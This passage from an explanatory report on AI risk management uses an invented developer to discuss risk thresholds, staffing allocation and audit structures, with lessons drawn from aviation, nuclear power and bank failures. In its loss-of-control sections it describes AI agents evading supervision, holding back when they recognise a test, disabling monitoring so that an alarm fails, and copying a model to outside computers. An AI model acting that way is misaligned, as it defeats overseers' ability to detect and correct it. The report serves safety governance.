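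Calder therefore adds a second key control indicator, the number of hours between the first use of a new trick and a working fix. It treats 3,000 trials without a failure as evidence about known kinds of attack, and does not claim this shows that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. It also counts the serious attempts its investigators discover, because a rise from 20 to 40 a year would halve the failure rate it can allow.

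### Measuring bias directly

Calder can measure bias without a chain of estimates about attackers. The directors accept $80 million a year of harm from biased outputs. At $100 of harm for each application ranked too low, that allows 800,000 such applications a year. The model ranks 40 million applications a year from people with foreign-sounding names, so the limit is 2 in every 100.

The staff choose an indicator called the error-rate gap. It is the share of qualified applicants with foreign-sounding names whom the model wrongly leaves off a shortlist, minus the corresponding share for other qualified applicants. The shares are now 15 and 10 per cent. The gap of 5 percentage points accounts for the 2,000,000 applications in the harm table, and it has to fall to 2 points.

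A sample gives only an approximate gap. With *n* applications in each group and error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

If the error rates are 12 and 10 per cent, measuring the gap between them to within half a percentage point takes about 30,000 applications from each group. Swapping the names on identical applications takes fewer, because the two versions differ only in the name. If the application does worse with the foreign-sounding name in 4 per cent of pairs and better in 2 per cent, about 9,200 pairs give the same margin. Calder needs both tests, because a model that undervalues foreign degrees could pass the swapping test, where the degree stays the same when the name changes.

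The staff set a stop level of 2 points and a warning level of 1.5, because with a margin of error of half a point, a measured gap of 1.5 could mean a true gap of 2. If the measured gap reaches the warning level, they enlarge the sample and look for the cause. If it reaches the stop level, Calder must change the hiring product or stop selling it. Both levels fall as sales grow. If the model sorts twice as many applications, the stop level drops to 1 point, and the staff need about four times the sample to halve the margin of error.

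The threshold for fraud is even simpler. At $4,000 per fraud, a limit of $80 million allows 20,000 successful frauds out of 500,000 attempts, so the safeguards must stop 96 per cent of attempts, up from 90 per cent now. Calder can regularly check that figure against victims' complaints, but it will never have a similar check for pathogens.

A capability test would be of little use as a key risk indicator for bias. It measures the most a model can do when a skilled person tries to elicit it, whereas bias appears in ordinary use, without anyone trying to produce it. A model that can rank applicants fairly may still fail to do so when an employer gives it hurried instructions. The size of the gap also depends on which employers use the model and how short their shortlists are. A model's score on a science exam would not help Calder predict the gap, because a more capable model could have a larger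 or a smaller one.

### What aviation and nuclear power accept

American aviation rules limit the most serious failures to one per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues calculate is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The regulator sets this limit, and the companies that build and fly the planes have to meet it. Because the limit is a rate per hour, it permits more accidents as traffic grows, whereas Calder's limits are yearly totals.

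In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to Koessler and colleagues. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Calder's limit for catastrophic misuse is also 1 in 10,000, but the resemblance is misleading. The nuclear figure limits the danger to one person, while Calder's limits the chance of an event equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Spread over 8 billion people, Calder's limit gives each person about a 1-in-8-billion chance of dying in a year, far below the nuclear limit. Yet the directors have already recorded that Calder's limit is 100 times too loose by the British figure for industrial accidents that kill many people at once. The accident figure is the better comparison, because even a catastrophe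 hardly changes the average person's risk if its victims could be anywhere in the world.

Aircraft engineers cannot test a plane for a billion hours either, so they combine parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Calder could try this with two filters that each stop 97 per cent of attempts. Together they would stop 99.9 per cent if they failed independently, and testers could check each with about 100 trials. But the filters are less likely than a plane's systems to fail independently, because an attacker will look for one trick that defeats both.

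### What AI developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how each developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions; each of these four areas made up a quarter of the total score. Scores for setting a risk tolerance, which is part of analysing risks, were among the worst.

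| Developer | Overall score | Analysing and evaluating risk | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

None of the twelve developers stated a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, but didn't state what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage for certain kinds of misuse, but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

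Developers did somewhat better on indicators. OpenAI set a measurable level for AI that improves itself, defined as a generational leap between models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no developer scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. The evaluators' example of such a target is a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less for tracking external changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

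A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low marks. But the marks do reflect the evaluators' own view of good practice. The criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

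Stelling and colleagues judged what the documents promise and did not check what the companies do. A precise threshold could earn high marks even if it were far too loose. Other ratings rank the companies differently. For example, AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Several of the documents have changed since the evaluation. The evaluators scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later. OpenAI's newer framework still gives a severity but no probability.

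The law may even discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a missed target of 99.9 per cent is much easier to prove than a failure to act "as appropriate".

### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, encourages developers to set measurable thresholds. Signing is voluntary, but a developer of the most capable models can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, signatories define tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk itself.

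The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not yet reached, so the developer has to think about a more dangerous model before building it. The developer also writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later changes, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

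The score bands in Calder's misuse table would work as tiers, and Calder's model is in the third. One acceptance criterion would be that safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent of attempts on a model in that tier. For risks outside the four, including risks to fundamental rights, a signatory may use other criteria where tiers do not fit. Calder's error-rate gap could be one of these.

The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable at any tier. One signatory could set measurable tiers that allow a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe a year, while another could set tiers that allow 1 in 10,000. Regulators could at least ask the first signatory to justify the difference.

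### Assuming that the failure has happened

Calder's limit for loss of control is the hardest to test. The staff's estimate included a 1-in-10 chance that agents able and inclined to evade supervision would succeed. To meet the directors' limit, the staff could try to cut this to 1 in 100. They might test this by ordering agents to attempt sabotage and checking whether the monitoring program catches 300 attempts in a row. But an agent capable of evading supervision might also recognise a test and hold back. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance about such a model. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, safeguards of this kind were also the weakest part of the section on reducing risk, with a median score of 6 per cent.

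British banks set some thresholds without estimating a probability. Since March 2022, financial regulators have required them to set an impact tolerance for each important service, such as payments. This is the most disruption that the bank could tolerate, and it always includes a length of time. The bank then assumes that something has gone badly wrong and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance.

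Suppose a bank decides that customers can go without payment services for at most 12 hours. It runs an exercise simulating an attack that destroys its main data centre, and engineers need 20 hours to switch to the backup. The bank has exceeded its limit, and the rarity of such attacks does not excuse it.

For loss of control, Calder would assume that some of its agents have disabled the monitoring program and are hiding that they did so. The directors might require staff to notice within an hour and stop every agent within ten minutes of noticing, with no agent able to copy the model to an outside computer in the meantime. In the first drill, a small team secretly turns off monitoring for a few agents, and nobody notices for 26 hours because the alarm was part of the program that the team turned off. Calder can fix that within days, even if its staff still disagree about whether the yearly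 probability of losing control is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Impact tolerances suit failures that people can reverse. A bank can restore its payments, but once an agent has copied itself to computers that Calder does not own, a fast shutdown at Calder no longer ends the danger. The tolerances therefore cover only the early stage of losing control, so the directors still need their limit on the probability of a disaster. A company that does well in drills might also take more chances with prevention.

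### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had many measurable risk limits in 2012, but it breached them while losing at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on recorded phone calls and nearly 90,000 documents, though four of the central figures in London refused to speak to investigators.

The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for loans. Its London traders held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank described these holdings as protection against a credit crisis. Their net face value rose from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The trades were so large that other traders called the person behind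 them the London Whale.

On 16 January 2012 the office broke its $95 million limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only about five trading days in 100. Its trades also pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million for four days, and notices of the breach went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million by email. Dimon told the investigators that he normally made such decisions in seconds, relying on his risk staff.

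According to the email, the problem would soon disappear because a new way of calculating value-at-risk would cut the office's figure by 44 per cent. An analyst who worked with the traders, and who had never built such a model before, had designed it at their supervisor's request. The bank's reviewers approved it on 30 January after a hurried check, and the office's measured risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although its holdings were the same. The analyst had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand each day, and a mistake in the calculations probably made markets look half as volatile as they were.

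Somebody had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. The traders used the extra room to buy more. They never broke the limit again under the new model, though they would have been over it continuously from mid-January under the old one.

The case for the change was respectable. The analyst pointed out that losses had not exceeded the old model's figure on any day in the previous year, which suggested that it overstated the risk. The bank also said it was preparing for new international rules. But in December the traders' supervisor had sent the head of the office a plan to reduce a measure of risk that determines how much capital the bank must hold. More than half of the planned reduction came from changing models, so people with that target were badly placed to judge which model was more accurate.

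They treated other warnings the same way. When the head of the office heard in February about a breach of a limit on sensitivity to credit markets, she replied, "I have no memory of this limit", and called it outdated. By mid-April the office was exceeding that limit by more than 1,000 per cent. When another measure indicated that the holdings could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, the office's chief market risk officer told a colleague that the numbers looked "like garbage". That estimate matched the eventual loss partly by luck, but it was right about the scale of the danger.

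The office exceeded its limits and loss warnings more than 330 times in four months. Its head stopped the trading on 23 March, but the bank ordered the traders to start selling only after the press had exposed them in April. The bank's main regulator had received the breach reports and advance notice of the new model but asked no questions about either.

The limits gave warning in time, but they failed because the people they were meant to restrain could change how the bank measured risk, and because senior managers raised a limit when they should have enforced it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers measured risk. Calder can adopt a broader rule that people bound by a threshold should not redefine it or the test it relies on.

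AI developers face the same temptation. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft was not binding, and this sequence does not prove why xAI dropped the thresholds, but removing a threshold just after crossing it gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious.

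Calder should be able to replace its tests, because some will turn out to be poor. The misuse team may propose a new test, but people outside the team must approve it after running it alongside the old one for three months. If the new test gives a lower estimate of the risk, the threshold becomes stricter in proportion until those outsiders are satisfied that the old test was wrong. For example, if 1 per cent of attacks get through in the old test and 0.1 per cent in the new one, the new result would appear to meet the directors' limit. But the rule lowers the permitted failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, so Calder is still ten times over.

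## Dividing staff, computing power and release time between harms

Calder exceeds all four of its numerical limits, so its directors approve 300 new safety posts (an invented number, like all of Calder's figures). The 100 existing safety staff keep their current work, because the harm table assumes that their safeguards stay in place. The head of misuse asks for 200 of the new posts and the head of alignment asks for 250. Banks have a method for settling disputes like this, although their business units compete for capital, not staff.

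### How banks share out capital

Economic capital is the amount of capital a bank calculates it needs to survive a very bad year, as distinct from the legal minimum that regulators set. The bank can base this on expected shortfall, the average loss in the whole bank's worst 1 per cent of years. It then works out how much of that average came from each business.

Suppose the invented bank from earlier, whose directors accept a loss of $1 billion in a very bad year, has three businesses.

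| Business (all figures invented) | Average loss in its own worst 1% of years | Average loss in the bank's worst 1% of years | Yearly profit after expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lending | $700 million | $600 million | $72 million |
| Share trading | $650 million | $500 million | $75 million |
| Government bonds | $150 million | A gain of $100 million | $5 million |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $152 million |

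The businesses do not all have their worst years together, so the bank needs $1 billion of capital and not $1.5 billion. Government bonds tend to gain value when companies fail, so they reduce the total even though they can lose money on their own. The bank then compares businesses by their risk-adjusted return:

Risk-adjusted return = profit after expected losses ÷ economic capital

Share trading earns 15 per cent on its $500 million and lending earns 12 per cent on its $600 million. The bank therefore has a reason to move capital from lending to share trading until the next million dollars would earn the same in either.

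Calder can use that last step when it assigns staff. The next person should go where they would prevent the most harm, which may not be where the harm is greatest. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe risk management as a way to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk.

Contributions to tail loss are less useful to Calder because they measure how much harm each source could do, not how much of it staff could prevent. Loss of control accounts for 91 per cent of the average harm in Calder's worst 1 per cent of years, and biased outputs account for about 0.2 per cent. If the directors divided the new posts in those proportions, work on bias would get half a post.

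Other parts of the banks' method do not apply to AI developers at all. A bank can use the same dollar of capital to cover a loss on loans or on shares, but a developer cannot replace a missing weapons expert with someone who tests job rankings. Banks also let a business unit take more risk if it earns enough. At Calder, the same rule would let a hiring product harm more applicants if it were profitable enough.

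### Three ways to divide 300 people

To compare different splits, Calder's staff assume that every 50 people working on a harm reduce it to 37 per cent of its previous level. The first 50 people on bias would cut it from $200 million a year to $74 million, and the next 50 would cut it to $27 million. For catastrophic harms, they apply the same formula to the yearly probability.

Harm left = present harm × e^(−people ÷ 50)

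Here e is about 2.718, and e⁻¹ is about 0.37. Each extra person removes about 2 per cent of the remaining harm, so the next person removes the most harm where the most remains.

The least-harm rule follows from this. Calder keeps adding people to whichever harm is largest until the same amount, *L*, remains of each:

People on a harm = 50 × ln(present harm ÷ *L*)

The symbol ln means the natural logarithm. The four answers add up to 300 when *L* is $56 million.

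Under a catastrophe-first rule, the developer meets the two catastrophic limits before doing anything else. Each requires a tenfold cut, which takes 50 × ln 10 = 115 people. The developer splits the other 70 people evenly between bias and everyday misuse. Under an every-limit rule, the developer hires enough people to meet all four limits.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Least harm | Catastrophe first | Every limit |
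|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | 64 people, $56m left | 35 people, $99m left | 46 people, $80m left |
| Everyday misuse | 64 people, $56m left | 35 people, $99m left | 46 people, $80m left |
| Catastrophic misuse | 29 people, $56m left | 115 people, $10m left | 115 people, $10m left |
| Loss of control | 144 people, $56m left | 115 people, $100m left | 115 people, $100m left |
| Total, before rounding | 300 people, $224m left | 300 people, $309m left | 322 people, $270m left |

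The least-harm rule breaks one limit, because it leaves about a 1-in-1,800 yearly chance of catastrophic misuse and the directors accept only 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe-first rule meets both limits on catastrophic harm but leaves each frequent harm at $99 million a year, above the $80 million limit.

The catastrophe-first rule puts fewer people on loss of control than the least-harm rule does, because it stops adding them once the risk is down to the limit. Compared with the least-harm rule, it makes a $100 billion attack much less likely but a $1 trillion disaster almost twice as likely. The average harm in the worst 1 per cent of years is about $11 billion under both rules, so Calder would accept $85 million a year of extra expected harm for almost no reduction in tail risk. This happens because the directors set the same 1-in-10,000 limit for two disasters of very different sizes. A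 director who cares most about tail risk should ask for a stricter limit on loss of control.

Minimising tail risk alone would be even worse for the victims of frequent harms. It would assign 208 people to loss of control, 92 to catastrophic misuse and nobody new to bias or fraud.

All these figures depend on the probability of loss of control, about which Calder's staff disagree by a factor of 100. The next table shows how the least-harm split changes with that probability. The third row uses the average of the staff's three estimates.

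| Yearly chance of loss of control (invented) | Bias | Everyday misuse | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Staff needed to meet every limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 92 | 58 | 58 | 207 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 | 64 | 29 | 144 | 322 |
| 1 in 270 | 47 | 47 | 13 | 193 | 387 |
| 1 in 100 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 230 | 437 |

In the bottom row, no new staff work on catastrophic misuse, although an attack is just as likely as before. The least-harm rule moves staff away from misuse because loss of control now looks so much worse.

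The staffing figures also depend on the assumption about what 50 people can achieve. If it took 100 people to cut the risk of losing control to 37 per cent of its original level, meeting that limit would take 230 people instead of 115, and Calder would need 437 in total. Calder can check the assumption for fraud against victims' complaints but can't check it that way for loss of control, so the 115 in the table is far less reliable than the 46 for fraud.

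### What to do when there are too few people

Calder has 300 new posts and needs 322 people to meet its limits. The simplest answer is to hire 22 more.

Calder could also limit the uses it sells the model for. If the model sorted 36 per cent fewer job applications, the harm from bias would fall by the same proportion without any improvement to the model. Calder would then need 24 people on bias instead of 46 and could meet every limit with its existing staff. This would reduce revenue, but it would take effect at once and would not depend on a guess about what researchers will achieve.

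Delaying the next release would give the company time to recruit. But customers would keep using the old model in the meantime, so a delay prevents only the harm that the new model would add. If Calder waits three weeks and nobody uses that time to test or repair anything, the same harm starts three weeks later.

Otherwise, the directors can change the risk appetite. Raising both frequent-harm limits to $100 million would make the catastrophe-first split acceptable. The directors would have to vote for the change and explain it to job applicants and fraud victims. If they adopt that split without the vote, the staffing plan will allow $99 million of harm when the stated limit is $80 million.

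### Machines and weeks

A developer can run out of computing power before it runs out of staff. Suppose each person working on a catastrophic harm needs four machines, because the tests run large models for days, and each person working on a frequent harm needs one. The least-harm split then needs about 820 machines and the catastrophe-first split needs 990. If Calder has 900 and chooses the catastrophe-first split, more than 20 of the people it assigned to catastrophic harms would be waiting for machines. It would then do better to spend its next million dollars on machines than on hiring.

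Unlike staff and computing power, release time can be shared, because every team can test during the same weeks. Calder planned eight weeks of testing before its next release. Its bias test takes two weeks, its weapons test six and its loss-of-control test ten, so if they run side by side, the release slips by two weeks. The bias test could also run for ten weeks without delaying the release further. Because the longest test determines the date, Calder doesn't need to divide the weeks between harms unless the teams are competing for the same machines.

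The teams also need time to fix what they find. If retraining the model to remove a bias takes three weeks, the two-week bias test has to start by the end of week five. A team that starts the test in week eight can finish it before the release but won't have enough time to retrain the model.

### Safeguards that help or hurt elsewhere

In the formula, each person works on one harm, but many safeguards reduce several. Under the least-harm split, adding one person to either fraud or catastrophic misuse prevents about $1.1 million of harm a year. Someone who improves jailbreak defences may be only 60 per cent as effective against each, but would prevent about $1.3 million a year in total. Calder should therefore fill some posts on shared safeguards before it divides the remaining staff between harms.

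Experts think some safeguards help across very different harms. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safeguards and four kinds of risk, including weapons and discrimination. For every risk, more than 60 per cent agreed that each of three safeguards would help: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks before release. Experts also chose these three most often for their preferred combinations. Opinions of some other safeguards depended on the harm. Three-quarters agreed that restricting a model's capabilities would reduce the risk from weapons, but only a third agreed that it would reduce discrimination.

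The experts gave their opinions on how effective each measure would be if the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it. Fewer than 8 per cent of them worked in industry. The three measures they favoured most mainly find problems rather than fix them. An outside auditor can tell Calder that its rankings are biased, but Calder still needs people to change the model.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates, includes a safeguard shared across several threats. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic could use these records to detect a spy, a dishonest employee or an AI system sabotaging its own training. These are all mainly catastrophic concerns, so the example does not show that one project can address both catastrophic and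 frequent harms.

Some safeguards reduce one harm but increase another. Suppose Calder's fraud team builds a filter that suspends accounts whose messages resemble a scam. It prevents 10,000 frauds a year, worth $40 million, but wrongly suspends 100,000 honest customers, mostly people who write in a second language, at a cost of $100 each. The filter prevents $30 million of harm overall, so it would pass the least-harm rule. However, the $10 million of new discrimination uses up an eighth of the directors' limit for biased outputs. The fraud team should have to get the bias team's agreement before switching the filter on, and perhaps lend that team some people.

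Reducing frequent harms can also increase the risk of losing control of an AI system. Calder might cut fraud by letting an AI agent read customers' messages and close accounts without human approval. If that agent later resisted supervision, it could use this access to do more damage.

### People who cannot switch, and work that cannot wait

Calder can't reassign staff as easily as a bank can move money between trading desks. Its 38 fraud investigators know how criminals open accounts, but few of them could design an experiment to catch an AI system hiding its intentions. There may also be few suitable people to hire. If Calder can find only 90 people to work on loss of control, the chance of disaster will fall to about 1 in 6,000 a year, which is still above the limit. Approving more posts wouldn't help, so the directors would have to narrow what the agents are allowed to do.

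The formula also assumes that people prevent harm in the year they do the work. Suppose a monitoring system for more capable agents takes 20 people two years to build and is useless until they finish. A company that divides its staff every January according to what would prevent the most harm that year will never start building it. Calder therefore needs to reserve some posts for long projects and judge those projects by whether they meet their intermediate goals.

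Anthropic's roadmap shows how near-term work can displace longer-term work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from May to September so that staff could work on a long list of smaller security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. Early discussions had also made it doubt that one of the moonshot ideas, isolated networks, was feasible within the next year or two. The postponement was sensible, but a company can find a sensible reason to postpone a project every few months, and its deadlines may not move. Anthropic's target for the smaller improvements was July 2027, even though it thought its systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

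### Two banks that got the size of a risk wrong

All three rules start from the harm table, so if a figure in it is far too low, each rule will assign too few people to that harm. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, badly underestimated a rare loss, and the American bank Wells Fargo badly underestimated a frequent harm.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, UBS's investment bank bundled American mortgage securities together and sold them in slices. Investors in the top slice, called "super senior", would lose money only after the lower slices had lost all their value. Rating agencies gave these top slices their highest grade, but they paid so little interest that outsiders did not much want them. UBS kept those it had created and bought another $20.8 billion from other firms, according to its report to shareholders, which the financial writer Felix Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior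 Bonds*. It ended up holding $50 billion. Its traders considered many of these slices "fully hedged" even though UBS had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses.

The bank's risk models were consistent with the traders' view. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation by UBS's supervisor, found that the bank counted these holdings as adding nothing to its value-at-risk, its main estimate of possible trading losses. The holdings therefore disappeared from key risk reports. They also needed very little capital, which made a poor investment look excellent. In an invented example, $1 billion of securities earns $2 million a year after costs, a return of 0.2 per cent on the money invested. If the bank thinks it needs only $5 million of capital against them, the risk-adjusted return is 40 per cent.

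UBS also lent to its own businesses at the same favourable rate however risky their plans were, and most had no limit on the volume they could hold. Its directors were cautious at the time, and the bank repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits. But strict value-at-risk limits could not restrain a holding whose risk the bank had measured as zero. The internal auditors warned that highly rated slices could lose their protection suddenly. A committee ordered a review of the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun.

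By the middle of 2008, UBS had written down its super-senior holdings by $21.7 billion, about 43 per cent of their value. UBS (2010) later told shareholders that its write-downs from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009 totalled more than 50 billion Swiss francs, and that the Swiss government had injected 6 billion francs of capital. In its results for early 2008, quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said value-at-risk was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for such holdings.

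The same thing could happen at Calder if the directors were persuaded that loss of control was very unlikely. If they put its yearly chance below about 1 in 46,000, Calder would assign no new staff to it under the least-harm rule. Product managers would also see little reason not to run ten times as many agents. The Swiss regulator thought a ceiling on volume would have counterbalanced UBS's faulty measurement. Calder could likewise cap the number of agents that can change its software and keep a minimum number of people on loss of control, whatever the current estimate.

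Wells Fargo branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not asked for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Each account did little or no financial damage. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors says that the bank's control departments saw the abuses as "a tolerable number of minor infractions or victimless crimes". Until well into 2015, staff wrongly believed that customers had suffered no harm, and they counted only fees and penalties as harm, not the misuse of customers' personal information.

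Each department looked at individual cases. The lawyers considered the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which was small. The personnel department had a lot of information about misconduct but no way to combine it. In late 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for these abuses, roughly 1 per cent of the division's staff. He took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs correctly.

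He could have learned otherwise from the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, which fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Customers leave accounts empty for many reasons, but the steady fall suggested that the bank was selling more accounts people didn't want.

The directors who commissioned the report had an interest in blaming managers, although they also admitted that they should have acted sooner. Their main conclusion is persuasive because allegations and dismissals rose as the sales targets became harder to meet, and fell after the bank eased them. For years the bank had responded with training, monitoring and dismissals. In 2016 it abolished the targets, which required no extra investigators. Before Calder assigns 46 more people to work on bias, it should check whether it pays its salespeople a bonus for persuading employers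 to reject applicants without reading their applications.

### Should either kind of harm come first?

Better estimates would not end the argument between Calder's directors, because some of them think one kind of harm deserves priority whatever the table shows.

Those who would put present harms first argue that Calder can measure its bias and count the applicants, whereas its figure for loss of control is three guesses multiplied together. If it spends money based on a bad guess, it may achieve nothing and never find out. The other side replies that a probability nobody can measure isn't necessarily small. For some disasters, the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself, so a company that waits for evidence would act too late. This is a good reason to assign some staff to catastrophic harms, but not all of them, since anybody can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh every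 other concern.

Fairness is a better argument for putting present harms first. Rejected applicants gain little from Calder's product, and many already had worse chances of finding a job. On this view, Calder is wronging particular people now and should stop before it protects others from a remote danger, just as a factory that poisons a river cannot excuse itself by making its buildings earthquake-proof. But fairness also gives a claim to anyone Calder exposes without their consent to a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, because the exposure wrongs them even in years without an attack.

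The directors who would put catastrophes first argue that a company can correct a biased model and compensate its victims, but cannot bring back the dead. Some would also count the people who will never be born if a disaster ends civilisation. These directors also argue that courts, regulators and employers already work on discrimination, while only Calder's staff can study a model before its release. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because only Calder can retrain a model that produces biased rankings, even if a court can fine the company for them.

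Absolute priority for catastrophes would also mean that nobody ever worked on bias, because the chance of a catastrophe never reaches zero and there would always be a reason to assign the next person to reducing it. The catastrophe-first rule avoids this by giving catastrophes priority only until their risk falls to a limit. Anyone who defends that rule accepts that, beyond some point, saving an applicant from losing an interview matters more than a further small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

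Other directors reject giving priority to either kind of harm. One proposes assigning 150 people to each, because an equal split would not need revising if the estimates changed. If each group divided its people evenly, about $335 million a year of harm would remain, $110 million more than under the least-harm rule, and Calder would miss both catastrophic limits.

Another director thinks the dispute is a mistake, because Calder could move people from the teams that make its models more capable instead of reassigning safety staff. The directors often do have this option when they set the yearly budget, and they should consider it before they trade protection for applicants against protection for the possible victims of a pathogen. But a manager with one free engineer this week and two tests to run still has to choose between the tests.

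The least-harm rule is also neutral, because a dollar of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. But under this rule, a large enough number in one row can justify moving any number of staff away from another. The every-limit rule gives each group of victims a minimum of protection, however large the numbers for other groups are. That protection is only as good as the limits, and meeting them all can require more staff than are available.

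Calder's directors choose the every-limit rule and approve the 22 extra posts. Until those posts are filled, the model will sort 36 per cent fewer job applications. The directors also record that, even after the posts are filled, Calder is expected to do $46 million more harm a year than it would under the least-harm rule with 22 fewer people.

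## Deciding who owns, challenges and audits each risk

Calder's directors have decided how many people will work on each harm, but not who can tell those people that their work isn't good enough. The head of alignment builds the program that monitors the company's AI agents, chooses how to test it and reports to the directors that it works. The alarm failed in the drill because it was part of that program, and somebody from another team might have questioned that design on the first day.

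### What each line does

Banks use the three lines of defence to make sure somebody asks such questions. In the first line, the traders and lenders who take the risk must also report what goes wrong, and their managers answer to the chief executive.

The second line advises and challenges the first. Its risk specialists and compliance lawyers propose limits and question the traders' estimates. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive but can also go directly to the board's risk committee, so the chief executive cannot easily suppress a warning.

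The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the first two. If the risk staff say they review the bond desk's exposure every evening, an auditor picks 30 evenings and asks for the records. The chief auditor reports to the board's audit committee, which should also decide the chief auditor's pay. Auditors do not design safeguards, because they would later have to inspect their own work.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, helped spread this model with a position paper in 2013 and revised the model in July 2020. The revision dropped "of defence" from the name, on the grounds that managing risk also helps an organisation reach its goals. It set out the board's duties more fully and described the lines as roles, so one team may perform both first-line and second-line roles. Internal audit must still be independent of management.

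That flexibility suits a small firm that cannot afford a separate risk department. But it would also let Calder describe its head of alignment as both lines at once, the arrangement under which the company missed the alarm.

### Who would do these jobs at an AI developer?

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI who worked with Koessler on risk thresholds, has proposed a way for AI developers to adopt the model. In his version, the first line consists of the managers in charge of each product or, at a company that mainly does research, the scientists who lead each project. One executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, has final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between executives because that would dilute it.

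He would give the second line's work to the risk management and legal teams, under a chief risk officer. He would generally not give it to a developer's existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Calder has another reason to avoid this, because its safety staff include alignment researchers, who build safeguards and so cannot also challenge them.

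Schuett wants the third line to be an internal audit team that can interview researchers, attend their meetings and hire outside testers. When he wrote in 2023, the big technology companies already had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's harms to society, while smaller AI research companies usually had none.

Calder's directors ask who does each job now.

| Harm (all entries invented) | Builds and owns the safeguard | Can refuse sign-off | Audits |
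|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | Nobody; research and legal share the work | Nobody | Nobody |
| Everyday misuse, mostly fraud | Head of misuse | Compliance manager | Outside accountants, once a year |
| Catastrophic misuse | Head of misuse | Head of misuse | Nobody |
| Loss of control | Head of alignment | Head of alignment | Nobody |

Fraud has all three lines because the bank that processes Calder's payments insisted on them. Bias has none, and loss of control has only the first, although its expected harm is five times that of fraud.

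### The case for the model, and how little evidence supports it

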